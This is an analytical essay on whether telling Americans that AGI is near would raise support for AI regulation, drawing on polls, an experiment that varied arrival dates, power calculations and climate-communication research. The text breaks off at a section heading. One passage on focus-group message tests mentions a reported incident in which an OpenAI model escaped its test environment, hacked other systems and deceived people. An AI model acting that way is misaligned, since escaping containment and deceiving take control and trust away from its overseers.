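Growing use of AI may have hidden a real effect of believing that AGI is near. About half of US adults used chatbots in early 2026, up from a third in 2024, although Pew had changed its question slightly. In Annenberg's summer poll, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of non-users. This gap does not prove that using AI makes people view it more favorably, because people who like AI are more likely to use it. If use does have that effect, its growth could have offset growing alarm and kept Pew's average flat.

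### How much room is left

Support for some rules is so high that no message could raise it much. With 86% already in favor of independent safety standards, a message that persuaded a tenth of everyone else would raise support by only 1.4 points. An experiment would need about 9,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If support had started at 50%, the same message would raise it by 5 points, and about 1,600 people in each group would be enough. The vaguest questions leave even less room for support to rise. Vigers and Lall found that 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules.

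This ceiling effect may explain why support for regulation has grown so little, but it cannot explain why concern stayed flat in Pew's polls, because concern was at 52% and had room to rise.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring poll, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 83% of the people who expected AI's impact to be "very negative" said the government had done too little, compared with 65% of the whole sample. As a rough estimate, support would rise by 18 points if a message made everyone as pessimistic as that group and if pessimism fully explained the group's views on regulation. Real messages have far smaller effects, and some of those pessimists probably already distrusted technology companies or wanted more regulation of everything.

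Support for stricter measures has more room to rise. Only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 21% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred a temporary ban to mandatory standards. News that AGI is near might move people from wanting AI slowed to wanting it stopped. An experiment that measured only support for safety standards would miss this shift, because those people would support the standards both before and after reading the news.

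## The experiment that varied the arrival date of transformative AI

Unlike polls, an experiment can separate the effect of believing that AGI is near from the effects of job fears, electricity bills and party politics. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran one in March 2024. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three texts, which gave 2026, 2030 or 2060 as the year when job-threatening "transformative AI" would arrive. In general, earlier dates did not make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of policies to deal with it.

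This is the most direct test so far of whether news that advanced AI is near raises support for government action. The result weakens the campaigners' case but doesn't refute it, because the experiment was too small to detect modest effects, the texts were about unemployment rather than safety, and they may have done little to change when respondents expected AI to take jobs.

### What respondents read and answered

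In each text, experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The control group received no timeline, according to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news release from Menon's university, UC Merced.

Respondents then estimated when automation would take their own jobs and other people's. They reported how confident they were in those estimates and how much they worried about job loss. They also gave their views on a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work), limits on automation, funding for job retraining, and more funding for AI research.

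Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which implies that a nearer threat should seem more concrete. If concreteness makes people worry and want protection, readers of the 2026 text should have been the most worried and the most supportive of these policies, and readers of the 2060 text the least.

### What changed and what did not

In the abstract, which UC Merced posted in October 2025, Menon and Zhang report that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. They also did not increase support for retraining, basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang compared everyone who read any of the three texts with the control group, they found that the readers were more concerned about technological unemployment but had not changed their policy preferences.

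The pooled result suggests only that reading about AI replacing workers can raise concern somewhat, whatever arrival date the text gives. It is not evidence that the prospect of AI arriving soon worries people, because the pool includes everyone who read that AI would arrive in 2060.

UC Merced was less careful in its news release. It wrote that shorter timelines had made respondents "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs, which would mean that a closer arrival date slightly increases worry. Later in the release, it wrote that people who read that AI was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people who read distant dates, which fits the abstract better.

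Only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss compared with the control group, which seems to be the opposite of what campaigners would expect. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* concluded that the 2060 forecast had caused more worry than the 2026 forecast, but that doesn't follow. To show it, Menon and Zhang would have to find a significant difference between the two groups of readers. Finding that only one group differs significantly from the control group is much weaker evidence.

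This pattern can easily arise even if all three texts have the same effect. Suppose each text raised worry by 0.1 standard deviations, which is just enough for the pooled comparison to be significant. With about 610 people in each group, each text on its own would have a 42% chance of producing a significant result. On average, slightly more than one of the three would do so, and if only one did, it could well be the 2060 text.

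According to ScienceBlog, the question was about job loss within the next decade. If so, a forecast of 2060 should have reassured readers, if anything, because it put the threat well outside that decade, and the list of endangered professions seems more likely than the date to have worried them.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

Four equal groups would have had 610 people each. For a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is

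√(0.25/610 + 0.25/610) ≈ 0.0286, or 2.86 percentage points.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or 5.6 points. If support for basic income had been the same among readers of the 2026 and 2060 texts, the true effect of the earlier date could still plausibly have been anywhere from a 5.6-point fall to a 5.6-point rise. If support had been three points higher among readers of the 2026 text, the difference would not have been statistically significant, but the true effect could plausibly have been a rise of as much as 8.6 points.

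To have the usual four in five chance of finding an effect, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 8 points, or 0.16 standard deviations. The chances for other effects are:

| True difference between two groups | Chance of a significant result |
| --- | --- |
| 2 points | 11% |
| 3 points | 18% |
| 5 points | 42% |
| 8 points | 80% |
| 10 points | 94% |

The null result is therefore good evidence against an effect of ten points or more. It says almost nothing about an effect of two or three points, which could still matter in a close vote. Researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group to have a four in five chance of finding a three-point effect. (Menon and Zhang may have done somewhat better than the table suggests if they adjusted for respondents' characteristics or combined several questions.)

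The pooled comparison, of 1,830 readers with 610 people in the control group, is a little more sensitive. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 6.5 points, or 0.13 standard deviations. But it can't be used to put a limit on how large the effect of an earlier date might be.

Short texts often have effects smaller than these thresholds. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed some respondents a pessimistic political statement about AI and automation. The share who wanted politicians to intervene was 6.7 percentage points higher than the control group's 64%. The statement contained more argument than a date does, since it also promised policies to protect workers. With groups of 610, an effect of that size would be significant only about 70% of the time. Battiston and colleagues could measure it reliably because they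 surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

Experiments on other subjects have produced even smaller effects. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had some people read an expert-written story about science funding or satellite cybersecurity, while others wrote about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Compared with the unrelated writing, the story changed policy support by about −0.06 standard deviations for science funding and 0.13 for cybersecurity. (These figures come from subtracting the published effects for a third group, which wrote personalized stories with an AI system, and each has a margin of error of roughly 0.15.)

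The same stories made the issues feel much closer, by about 0.44 and 0.52 standard deviations. Even if a text about AI worked as well as these stories, an experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's might be too small to detect its effect on policy support.

### Whether the texts changed what people expected

The experiment's closest thing to a manipulation check was its questions about when automation would take people's jobs. According to UC Merced, respondents predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but the shorter timelines did not meaningfully change their views on when jobs would be lost. Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation risks "stubborn".

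If those beliefs barely moved, the claim that nearness raises support failed at its first premise, and the experiment hardly tested the others. Suppose the 2026 text shifted expected dates by 0.1 standard deviations. For that shift to raise policy support by 0.16 standard deviations, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect, a shift of one full standard deviation would have to raise support by 1.6, which is implausibly large. In the 2023 AIMS data, even perceived risk, the strongest predictor of support for bans, had a coefficient of only 0.59. Believing that AI is near could therefore strongly affect policy views without producing a detectable effect in this experiment.

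This is a problem for Menon and Zhang's broader conclusion that their result fits with other research in which making people feel closer to a risk did not necessarily increase support for policies against it. Their respondents may never have felt closer to the risk, and none of the outcomes described above measures whether they did.

The questions about jobs are also an imperfect check on whether respondents believed the date they were given. A respondent could accept that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 and still expect hospitals to take another 20 years to replace their nurses, so unchanged estimates of job loss don't prove that respondents rejected the date. Asking respondents directly when they expected transformative AI to arrive would have measured that belief.

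Some respondents may also have already expected transformative AI by about 2026, so the 2026 text would have told them nothing new. In Zhang's 2018 survey with Allan Dafoe, the pooled forecasts of the US public gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026. Other samples have given later dates. GovAI cites a 2018 study by Walsh in which the median non-expert gave a 50% chance by 2039 and the median expert by 2061. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI.

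Comparing the 2026 text with the control group may understate the effect of nearness, because people who already expected transformative AI in 2026 had no reason to change their minds. Comparing the 2026 and 2060 texts avoids this problem. If readers had believed what they read, the two groups would have expected dates decades apart, whatever they expected before. Even in this comparison, the earlier date generally made no difference.

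An average can also hide opposite reactions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effects on work. The information reduced their concerns, but it changed their demand for policy in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs. A text that gives 2030 as the arrival date could also split readers, since some would have expected an earlier date and others a later one. Menon and Zhang's averages alone cannot rule that out.

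### Whether readers disbelieved the 2026 date

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have raised worry because it seemed more credible than the near ones. This is plausible because, in March 2024, readers of the 2026 text had to believe that AI could replace people as different as nurses and software engineers in less than three years, and most of them probably saw no sign of this at work.

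But the experiment provides little evidence for this explanation. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test the credibility of expert forecasts. They asked how confident respondents were in their own predictions, but a person can be very confident either because they believed the text or because they dismissed it. The higher worry among readers of the 2060 text could easily be due to chance, as the calculation above shows. The lack of change in expected job losses is consistent with respondents disbelieving the text, but also with them believing that employers will adopt AI slowly.

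If readers' disbelief explains the result, it is bad for campaigners who rely on near dates, but it does much less to undermine the idea that believing AGI is near would raise support. Researchers could test this explanation by asking readers how believable they found the forecast and checking whether the 2026 text scored lower.

### From jobs to safety rules

Campaigners for AI safety want rules that stop companies from building dangerous systems, whereas basic income and retraining help people cope after AI has taken their jobs. A person could therefore become very afraid of AGI without becoming more supportive of basic income or retraining.

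An earlier study, *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022), distinguished policies that compensate workers for technological change from "protectionist" policies that prevent it. It found that people who were concerned about technology supported slowing innovation down, but found little evidence that they wanted more compensation.

An experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), which Battiston and colleagues cite, is consistent with this. Workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected their support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. If that pattern is general, an experiment that measures only support for welfare could find no effect even if views on regulation changed.

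However, *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column by economists reposted on Naked Capitalism, describes an experiment in which fear of automation led workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution. This suggests that Menon and Zhang could have found an effect on support for basic income.

The question about limiting automation is a better measure of support for AI regulation, since such limits restrain the technology itself. Shorter timelines generally made no difference to these answers either. But limits on automation are still mainly a way to protect jobs. Someone happy for machines to do most of the work might oppose these limits but still want the government to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question about research funding is harder to interpret, because a frightened respondent might want more research to make AI safer or less research to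 slow it down.

The texts also gave readers no particular reason to want safety rules, because they described AI replacing workers rather than escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. A near date for one of those other threats might have a larger effect, because retraining and savings don't protect against them, or a smaller one, because job loss is far easier to imagine.

Another possibility is that dates matter less than beliefs about what AI will do when it comes. This seems to be true of experts' economic forecasts. Karger and Kuusela (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that these forecasts differed mainly because experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about the pace of AI progress. If ordinary people are similar, a nearer date will not turn optimists against AI.

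The finding that beliefs are hard to change probably applies to AGI better than the finding about policy does. Someone who doubts that AI will replace teachers within two years will probably also doubt that it will threaten humanity by then. Campaigners who cite dates would then face the same doubt in both cases, whatever rules they propose.

### Whether it would hold in late 2026

The experiment is now almost three years old, and its earliest date, 2026, has nearly passed, so that version of the text no longer works as a forecast. The 2030 version would now describe a threat about four years away instead of six. To repeat the experiment, researchers would have to decide whether to keep the same calendar years or the same number of years until the predicted arrival.

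The effect may be larger today. AI is far more capable than it was in March 2024, and Americans have become more afraid of AI's effect on jobs, so a near date may seem less absurd. A near date might also be news to many people. In a survey in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and 2037 among the public.

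The public expects slower progress than specialists do on a clearly defined milestone, whereas some American polls find very short AGI timelines. A message could therefore shorten some people's timelines, if they accept the correction. People who remember forecasts of mass unemployment by 2026 may have become more skeptical of the next predicted date.

Recent focus groups suggest that warnings about AI may be easier to believe when they describe a real incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of message testing, in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about catastrophic risks, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced those warnings with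 an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and said participants no longer saw future risks as implausible.

This was not a randomized experiment, and the researchers changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including adding a passage that acknowledged how much AI risk sounds like science fiction. They therefore can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the incident. They also didn't report varying any dates. Still, if real incidents have made people more willing to believe that AI could be dangerous, a near date might now change more minds than it did in 2024.

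An arrival date that frightened people would not necessarily change their policy views. In the July round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Their support therefore had little room to rise, at least for those policies.

### Other experiments on arrival dates

No one appears to have replicated Menon and Zhang's experiment or published another that randomly varies the stated arrival date of AGI or transformative AI. Climate researchers have tested messages that give different dates for the effects of global warming. Campaign groups may have tested AGI dates privately, since they rarely publish all their message tests.

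Zhang's earlier work is the closest thing to a replication of the policy result. *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) describes three experiments in which raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. This agreement makes it less likely that the later result was a fluke, but the earlier experiments predate ChatGPT and tested the effect of being aware of the threat, not of how soon people expected it.

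Fossett (2026), with colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Harvard Business School and Northwestern, registered a related trial on beliefs about technological progress, *Anticipating AI*. The researchers are keeping the treatments secret so that participants don't learn about them, but the treatments may vary the predicted speed of AI progress. However, the title suggests that the researchers are mainly interested in what people decide to learn, not in what they want governments to do.

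Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to measure support for AI-specific regulation among 1,500 people. Participants would watch a video about technology replacing workers, one about technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economics video. Half would also see a phrase reminding them of advances in AI before they answered. The experiment could show whether beliefs about AI's effects on work, or simply thinking about AI's progress, change views on regulation, but not whether expecting transformative AI to arrive sooner changes them.

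*The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, describes an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about the risk to their own jobs. This comes closer to making the threat personal, but it too changes beliefs about how large the risk is, not when it will arrive.

Advocates have mostly compared topics and arguments. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents to see which harms, such as those to jobs and children, would engage the public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tested how compelling people found various arguments for AI risk. A commenter on the second study predicted that many unworried people would worry a lot more if they agreed that AGI was near. To test that prediction, researchers would need to persuade people that AGI is near,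 then ask how worried they are and what rules they want for AGI.

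## Psychological distance and what climate research found

Climate researchers have been testing the idea behind Menon and Zhang's experiment for more than a decade. Many suspected that people do little about climate change because it feels far away, so they tried to make it feel closer. They often succeeded, at least partly, but this did not reliably make people more willing to support climate policies or change their own behavior.

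### What construal level theory predicts

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out the theory in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). In their account, something can be distant in four ways, depending on when it happens, where it happens, whom it happens to, and whether it happens at all. The theory predicts that more distance of any kind makes people think about it more abstractly.

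*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest will probably think of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating a couple's love. The day before, the guest is more likely to think about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

According to Trope and Liberman, in *Temporal Construal*, abstract features of an event influence people's responses more when the event is far in the future than when it is near. Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change*, explain that concrete information, such as costs and benefits, matters more in decisions when an issue feels close, while values, such as political ideology, matter more when it feels distant. Nearness should therefore change how people decide,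 but not necessarily make them act. The theory doesn't go as far as campaigners, who tend to assume that concrete thoughts about AGI would frighten people and that frightened people would want rules.

Suppose a voter believes on principle that no company should build a machine that nobody can control. While AGI seems decades away, that principle may be all she considers. If she learns that AGI is two years away, she may start to think about her pension fund's technology shares or the AI tools she uses at work, and become less sure that she wants a ban. A voter who dislikes regulation on principle might become more open to it, because specific dangers now matter more to him than his ideology. The theory cannot predict which of these voters is more common.

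*The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012), an early climate study, describes two competing predictions about distance. Construal level theory predicts that distance helps people act on their core values, while goal-setting theory suggests that specific goals, which people associate with closeness, are better at getting them to act. The paper cites some earlier evidence for the first prediction, an experiment by Rabinovich and colleagues in which getting people to focus on the future made their intentions and behavior more consistent with their environmental attitudes.

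*“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* reports two later experiments that tested whether distance changes what people base their decisions on. Participants who focused on distant effects of climate change relied more on their skepticism when judging the risks and deciding what to support, while those who focused on nearby effects relied more on fear. However, the expected pattern for fear appeared only when the researchers used participants' own reports of fear, not when they tried to raise or lower it, so the experiments do not establish that fear drove the decisions.

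### Whether distance makes people think abstractly

The theory's central claim is now in doubt. Calderon and colleagues ran a replication with 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. They randomly assigned each person to think about something close or distant, in one of the four senses. Participants then completed a standard questionnaire about whether they saw everyday actions in terms of their purpose or the steps involved.

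Distance in time made people think more abstractly by only 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. The effect was 0.04 for distance in space, compared with 0.55 originally, and 0.03 for likelihood. Social distance appeared to have the opposite of the predicted effect, but this disappeared once the researchers accounted for some of the abstract answers also being more pleasant.

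*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented at SIPS's 2025 conference on improving psychological research, reports similar results from another team. The team repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times the original size, and 19 failed to replicate.

Defenders of the theory responded to the larger replication with a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argue that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the study's language, that some translations changed the meaning of the materials, and that some attempts to vary distance were weak or confusing. They also found an effect of distance in time, both in a reanalysis of part of the data and in a new study. These complaints are reasonable, but even if better methods tripled the 0.08 effect, it would still be only about a quarter of the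 original effect.

If a near date barely makes people's thoughts more concrete, Menon and Zhang's result is less surprising, since they based their prediction on this theory. But a near date could also raise worry for reasons unrelated to abstraction. For example, someone who hears that AGI is two years away may worry about having less time to retrain or save money. Calderon and colleagues tested only how abstractly people think, not the effects on attitudes and behavior.

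### What climate researchers found

Spence and colleagues analysed interviews with 1,822 people in Britain in early 2010. Respondents who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it. But those who thought it would hit developing countries hardest, which is a kind of distance, were more prepared to act. The researchers recommended that campaigners describe both local and distant effects where appropriate.

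Later surveys were also mixed. Keller and colleagues reviewed 84 studies from 2010 onward, 33 of which measured people's sense of distance without trying to change it. Several of those 33 found that people who felt closer to climate change were more willing to act on it, while others found no direct link. In one study, concern fully accounted for the relationship between seeing climate change as close in time and supporting policy, which is the pattern campaigners' reasoning about AGI implies. In another, people who saw climate change as affecting nearby places and people like themselves felt more dread, but those who saw it as close in time did not.

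The other 51 studies were experiments. In the most common kind, researchers used news stories, videos, maps or a video game to describe the effects of climate change either nearby or far away. Of the 23 such studies that checked whether the descriptions had worked, 13 found that the descriptions had changed every form of distance (or abstraction) they targeted, and seven reported partial success.

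The effects on behavior and policy support were mixed. Keller and colleagues cite one experiment in which closeness increased pro-environmental intentions, one in which it reduced them and one in which it made no difference. The experiment that found an increase showed videos to 333 Australians. Videos about nearby effects made climate change feel more likely and closer geographically and socially, but not significantly closer in time, which is the form of distance that an AGI forecast is meant to reduce.

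In a study published in 2019, Matto Mildenberger, Mark Lubell and Michelle Hummel surveyed 2,201 people in the San Francisco Bay Area and showed some of them a map of the flooding that sea-level rise could cause in their own zip code. Keller and colleagues list this experiment as making no difference, but the 2035 Initiative's *Top-down maps of sea-level rise can undermine public concern* reports that the maps made people less concerned, especially those who accepted climate science. Their willingness to pay for protection against flooding did not fall.

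The maps may have reassured people by drawing attention to whether their own homes would flood and away from damage to roads and the local economy. A follow-up by Mildenberger, Marlon and colleagues, *Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities*, supports this explanation. Maps again reduced concern, even among some residents who face future flooding, but telling people how sea-level rise would affect their commute made them more worried. A local message can therefore raise or lower concern depending on which facts it includes. A text about AGI could similarly reassure people if it listed the jobs most at risk and theirs was not on the list.

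### Why the experiments disagree

It is hard to change psychological distance without changing anything else. Wang, Tan and Tsai (2025), in *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences*, discuss an experiment in which Minnesotans read about climate change harming people in either Minnesota or Kenya. Those who read about Kenya felt closer to climate change and were more willing to donate, probably because they found it easier to believe that Kenyans would suffer. McDonald, Chai and Newell had warned in a 2015 review that people may judge a disaster to be less likely when it is set close to home, which could cancel out the benefit of making it local.

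Dates for AGI raise the same difficulty. If Menon and Zhang's readers found the 2026 date hard to believe, the date may have made AI seem closer in time but less likely.

Wang and colleagues asked 700 Republicans about imaginary natural disasters to separate the effects of the four kinds of distance. They randomly and independently varied each disaster's place, timing, likelihood, victims and severity. Attitudes toward climate action were two to five percentage points more favorable when the victims belonged to the respondents' own social groups. Severity also affected attitudes, but place, timing and likelihood generally did not. The study is an unpublished draft and covers only one party. If its result applies to AI, though, campaigners would gain more from saying whom AGI will affect than from saying when it will arrive.

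The effects may also have been weak because climate change already felt close to most people. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) found that most people in opinion polls see climate change as happening now and nearby. Ben Newell, who co-wrote the 2015 review, summarized the evidence in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), which included 27 polls from countries such as China, the United States and Australia. Even in 1997, almost half of US respondents believed that climate change was already occurring. The researchers also examined 30 experimental studies and found very little evidence that trying to change people's sense of distance increases climate action.

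Newell thinks campaigners should spend less effort on making climate change feel near and more on persuading people that they can act and that their actions will work. He also worries that people who keep hearing that everyone else considers climate change a distant problem may see less reason to act themselves. Van Valkengoed told Grist that the myth that most people see climate change as distant may partly explain why people underestimate how much others care. Campaigners who complain that the public has no idea how near AGI is could be making the same mistake, especially in the United States, where many people already give early dates for its arrival.

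Making a threat local can still help get people's attention. Stockholm School of Economics' *When climate risk hits home, people listen* describes a field experiment with nearly 13,000 homeowners in wildfire-prone parts of Australia. Homeowners paid more attention to emails about preparing for disasters when the emails mentioned their suburb. But these homeowners could protect their own houses by following the advice, whereas supporting an AI law gives a person no such direct benefit.

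### A test in 63 countries

Small studies that measure different things are hard to compare, so *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions proposed by behavioral scientists in a single study of 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention aimed to reduce the psychological distance of climate change. Another used "doom and gloom" messages about its consequences to provoke negative emotions. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

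The researchers measured four outcomes. They asked how strongly participants believed in climate change and how much they supported nine policies, such as higher carbon taxes, both on scales from 0 to 100. They also asked whether participants would share climate information on social media. Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, searching for particular combinations of digits, and the researchers paid for one tree per completed page.

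Reducing distance strengthened belief more than any other intervention did, but only by 2.3 points. It also increased policy support, though by less than the most effective intervention, which was writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future. The letter raised support by 2.6 points. (These are points on a scale of agreement, so they do not mean that 2.6% of participants changed sides.)

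Messages that provoked negative emotions had by far their largest effect on sharing, raising the proportion of people willing to share the information by 12.1 percentage points compared with the control group. But the same messages seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people who initially had low to moderate belief in climate change. Alarming messages may therefore spread widely on social media while putting off the people campaigners most need to persuade.

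No intervention increased the number of trees planted, and both the distance and negative-emotion interventions appeared to reduce it. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so the drop may be partly because participants had less time or patience left for the task. When the researchers adjusted for intervention length, five other interventions appeared to increase tree planting, but some of the negative effects remained. The researchers also suggest that messages about the scale of the problem may have made planting a few trees seem pointless.

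Reducing psychological distance raised support for climate policy but apparently lowered tree planting, even though people who supported climate policy more also planted more trees within every group. Similarly, even if people who expect AGI soon are more supportive of regulation, persuading others that AGI is near could lower their support.

These results also help interpret Menon and Zhang's experiment. If answers about climate policy had a standard deviation of around 25 points, which is only a guess, the best of the 11 interventions raised support by about 0.1 standard deviations. Vlasceanu and colleagues could detect an effect that small because they had roughly 5,000 people in each group, but Menon and Zhang would probably have missed it.

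In a linked study, academics and members of the public forecast how well each intervention would work on American participants. The academics did better than the public on belief and policy support, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting. This is a reason to be cautious about campaigners' confidence that people will act if they hear AGI is near.

### Stating that a threat is near and getting people to imagine it

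Participants in Menon and Zhang's experiment only read about when transformative AI would arrive. People can accept a date without picturing what it would mean for them. Researchers have recently used AI to help people imagine distant problems as part of their own lives, with more promising but uneven results.

Participants using Ashkinaze and colleagues' system, the As-If Machine, first answer questions about their circumstances. The system then writes the opening of a story about them, works out how the event might affect their life, and drafts a plot that connects the opening to that effect. The participant continues the story, and whenever they pause, the system suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore.

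The first experiment had 1,007 American participants. Those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second experiment, with 894 people, those using the system wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their everyday lives. The researchers compared these participants with people who read the expert-written stories described earlier and with people who used the same system to write about something unrelated. The table gives the differences between groups, measured in standard deviations.

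| Topic | Comparison group | Effect on closeness | Effect on policy attitudes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science funding | Read an expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Read an expert-written story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.90 | 0.67 |

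The stories made science funding and satellites feel closer by almost the same amount, but changed attitudes far more on satellites. Compared with unrelated writing, attitudes changed by about 0.13 standard deviations on science funding and about 0.74 on satellites for each standard deviation of added closeness. So closeness alone cannot determine how much people's policy views change.

Familiarity with the topic seems to explain some of the difference. Among people who knew little about science funding, the stories raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert-written story, and by 0.21 compared with unrelated writing. Among people who knew more, the effects were close to zero. Ashkinaze and colleagues also expected larger effects for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. But between the experiments they replaced two policy questions with seven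 sliders, chosen partly to avoid ceiling effects. Some of the difference may therefore come from better measurement.

Many people have given AGI little thought, which should make their views easier to change, as with satellites. However, most Americans already support AI safety standards, just as most already support science, so there may be little room for support to grow.

A climate experiment with AI-written letters was less successful. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) described two possible versions of 2050 to 1,654 American parents, one with strong climate action and one without. Some parents read a dry, factual report. Others read the same content in a letter written as if from an unnamed person in the future, or from their own child, whose name, age and location they had given to the AI.

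Both kinds of letter increased parents' empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for a package of climate policies or on how many donated a 50-cent bonus to a reforestation charity. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's. The margins of error for policy support were about 0.12 standard deviations, so a small effect is possible, but not one as large as the As-If Machine's effect on satellites. In an exploratory analysis, the letters also seemed to make parents think a good climate future was less likely.

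The researchers analyzed only parents who had read about both futures, which left 659 in the report group but 515 and 480 in the letter groups. If the groups began at about the same size, more parents gave up on the letters than on the report, and the remaining groups may no longer have been alike. This probably doesn't explain the letters' weak results, though, because parents who read both letters to the end were presumably more interested in climate change than those who gave up, which should have made the letters look more effective than they were.

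Participants may need to do some of the imagining themselves. In the 63-country test, people who wrote a letter to a child in the future became more supportive of climate policy. Users of the As-If Machine also wrote part of their own stories, while the parents only read. But these experiments also differed in topic, length and what the comparison groups did. To find out whether writing matters, researchers would need to have some people write a story and others read one with the same content.

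A technique that depends on several minutes of guided writing would be hard to use in a speech or a newspaper article. Campaigners who just announce a date for AGI are doing something much closer to what Menon and Zhang did.

### How far the analogy with AGI holds

Climate change is already causing visible damage, while most forecasters still place AGI in the future. UNSW reports that the share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, and that the bushfires of 2019–20 almost certainly contributed. But *Rising Seas, Rising Concerns* (Reny, Reeves and Christenson, 2022) reports that most research has found no long-lasting effect on opinions or behavior from even direct experience of climate change. The paper's own analysis of more than 519,000 survey respondents suggests that sea-level rise is an exception. If direct experience often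 doesn't change people's views for long, forecasts of AGI may change them even less.

A forecast about AGI, however, may tell people something new. Climate campaigners often told people that climate change was near when their audience already thought so. In Sweden, most respondents to the 2024 survey thought AGI would never arrive, so a message that it is near could change their expectations much more, provided that they accepted it.

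That condition is harder to meet for AGI than for climate change. Keller and colleagues found that people tended to be fairly certain that climate change is happening, but less sure how, when and where it would affect them. Many people doubt that AGI will happen at all. In the 63-country test, reducing psychological distance increased policy support among people with a moderate or strong belief in climate change but had little effect on skeptics. By analogy, a near date may raise support for AI rules only among people who already accept that AGI is possible.

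Scientists also disagree more about AGI than about climate change. *A Research Agenda for Climate Change Communication and Public Opinion* (Druckman, Bayes and Bolsen, 2019) notes that scientists agree unusually strongly that human activity has accelerated climate change, although the public does not fully share their view. Climate campaigners can point to that agreement, but a campaigner who says that AGI will arrive by 2029 has to rely on only some of the experts, and an opponent can easily find others who give a later date.

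Party politics probably makes climate opinion harder to change than opinion about AI. Reny and colleagues describe American views on human-caused climate change as polarized along party lines. In the AI Policy Institute's polling, Democrats and Republicans differ far less over mandatory AI standards. A similar message may therefore raise support for AI rules more than the disappointing climate results suggest, at least until the parties take clearer positions on those rules.

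The two kinds of policy also differ in who bears the burden. In one of the surveys that Keller and colleagues reviewed, Germans and Americans who saw climate change as close in time were more supportive of climate policy in general, but not of measures against eating meat or driving fossil-fuel cars. Safety testing for AI models would place little direct burden on most voters, so believing that AGI is near might raise support for testing more than believing that climate change is near raises support for a carbon tax. The difference would shrink if campaigners asked people to give up AI tools they use every day.

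## Dates and deadlines in climate messages

Many climate experiments on how distant a threat seems changed where it would strike or how vividly people pictured it. A few changed when it would strike, which is the kind of information an AGI forecast gives. In those few, earlier dates did not generally raise support for climate policy, and American conservatives sometimes responded better to later dates.

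### Departure dates

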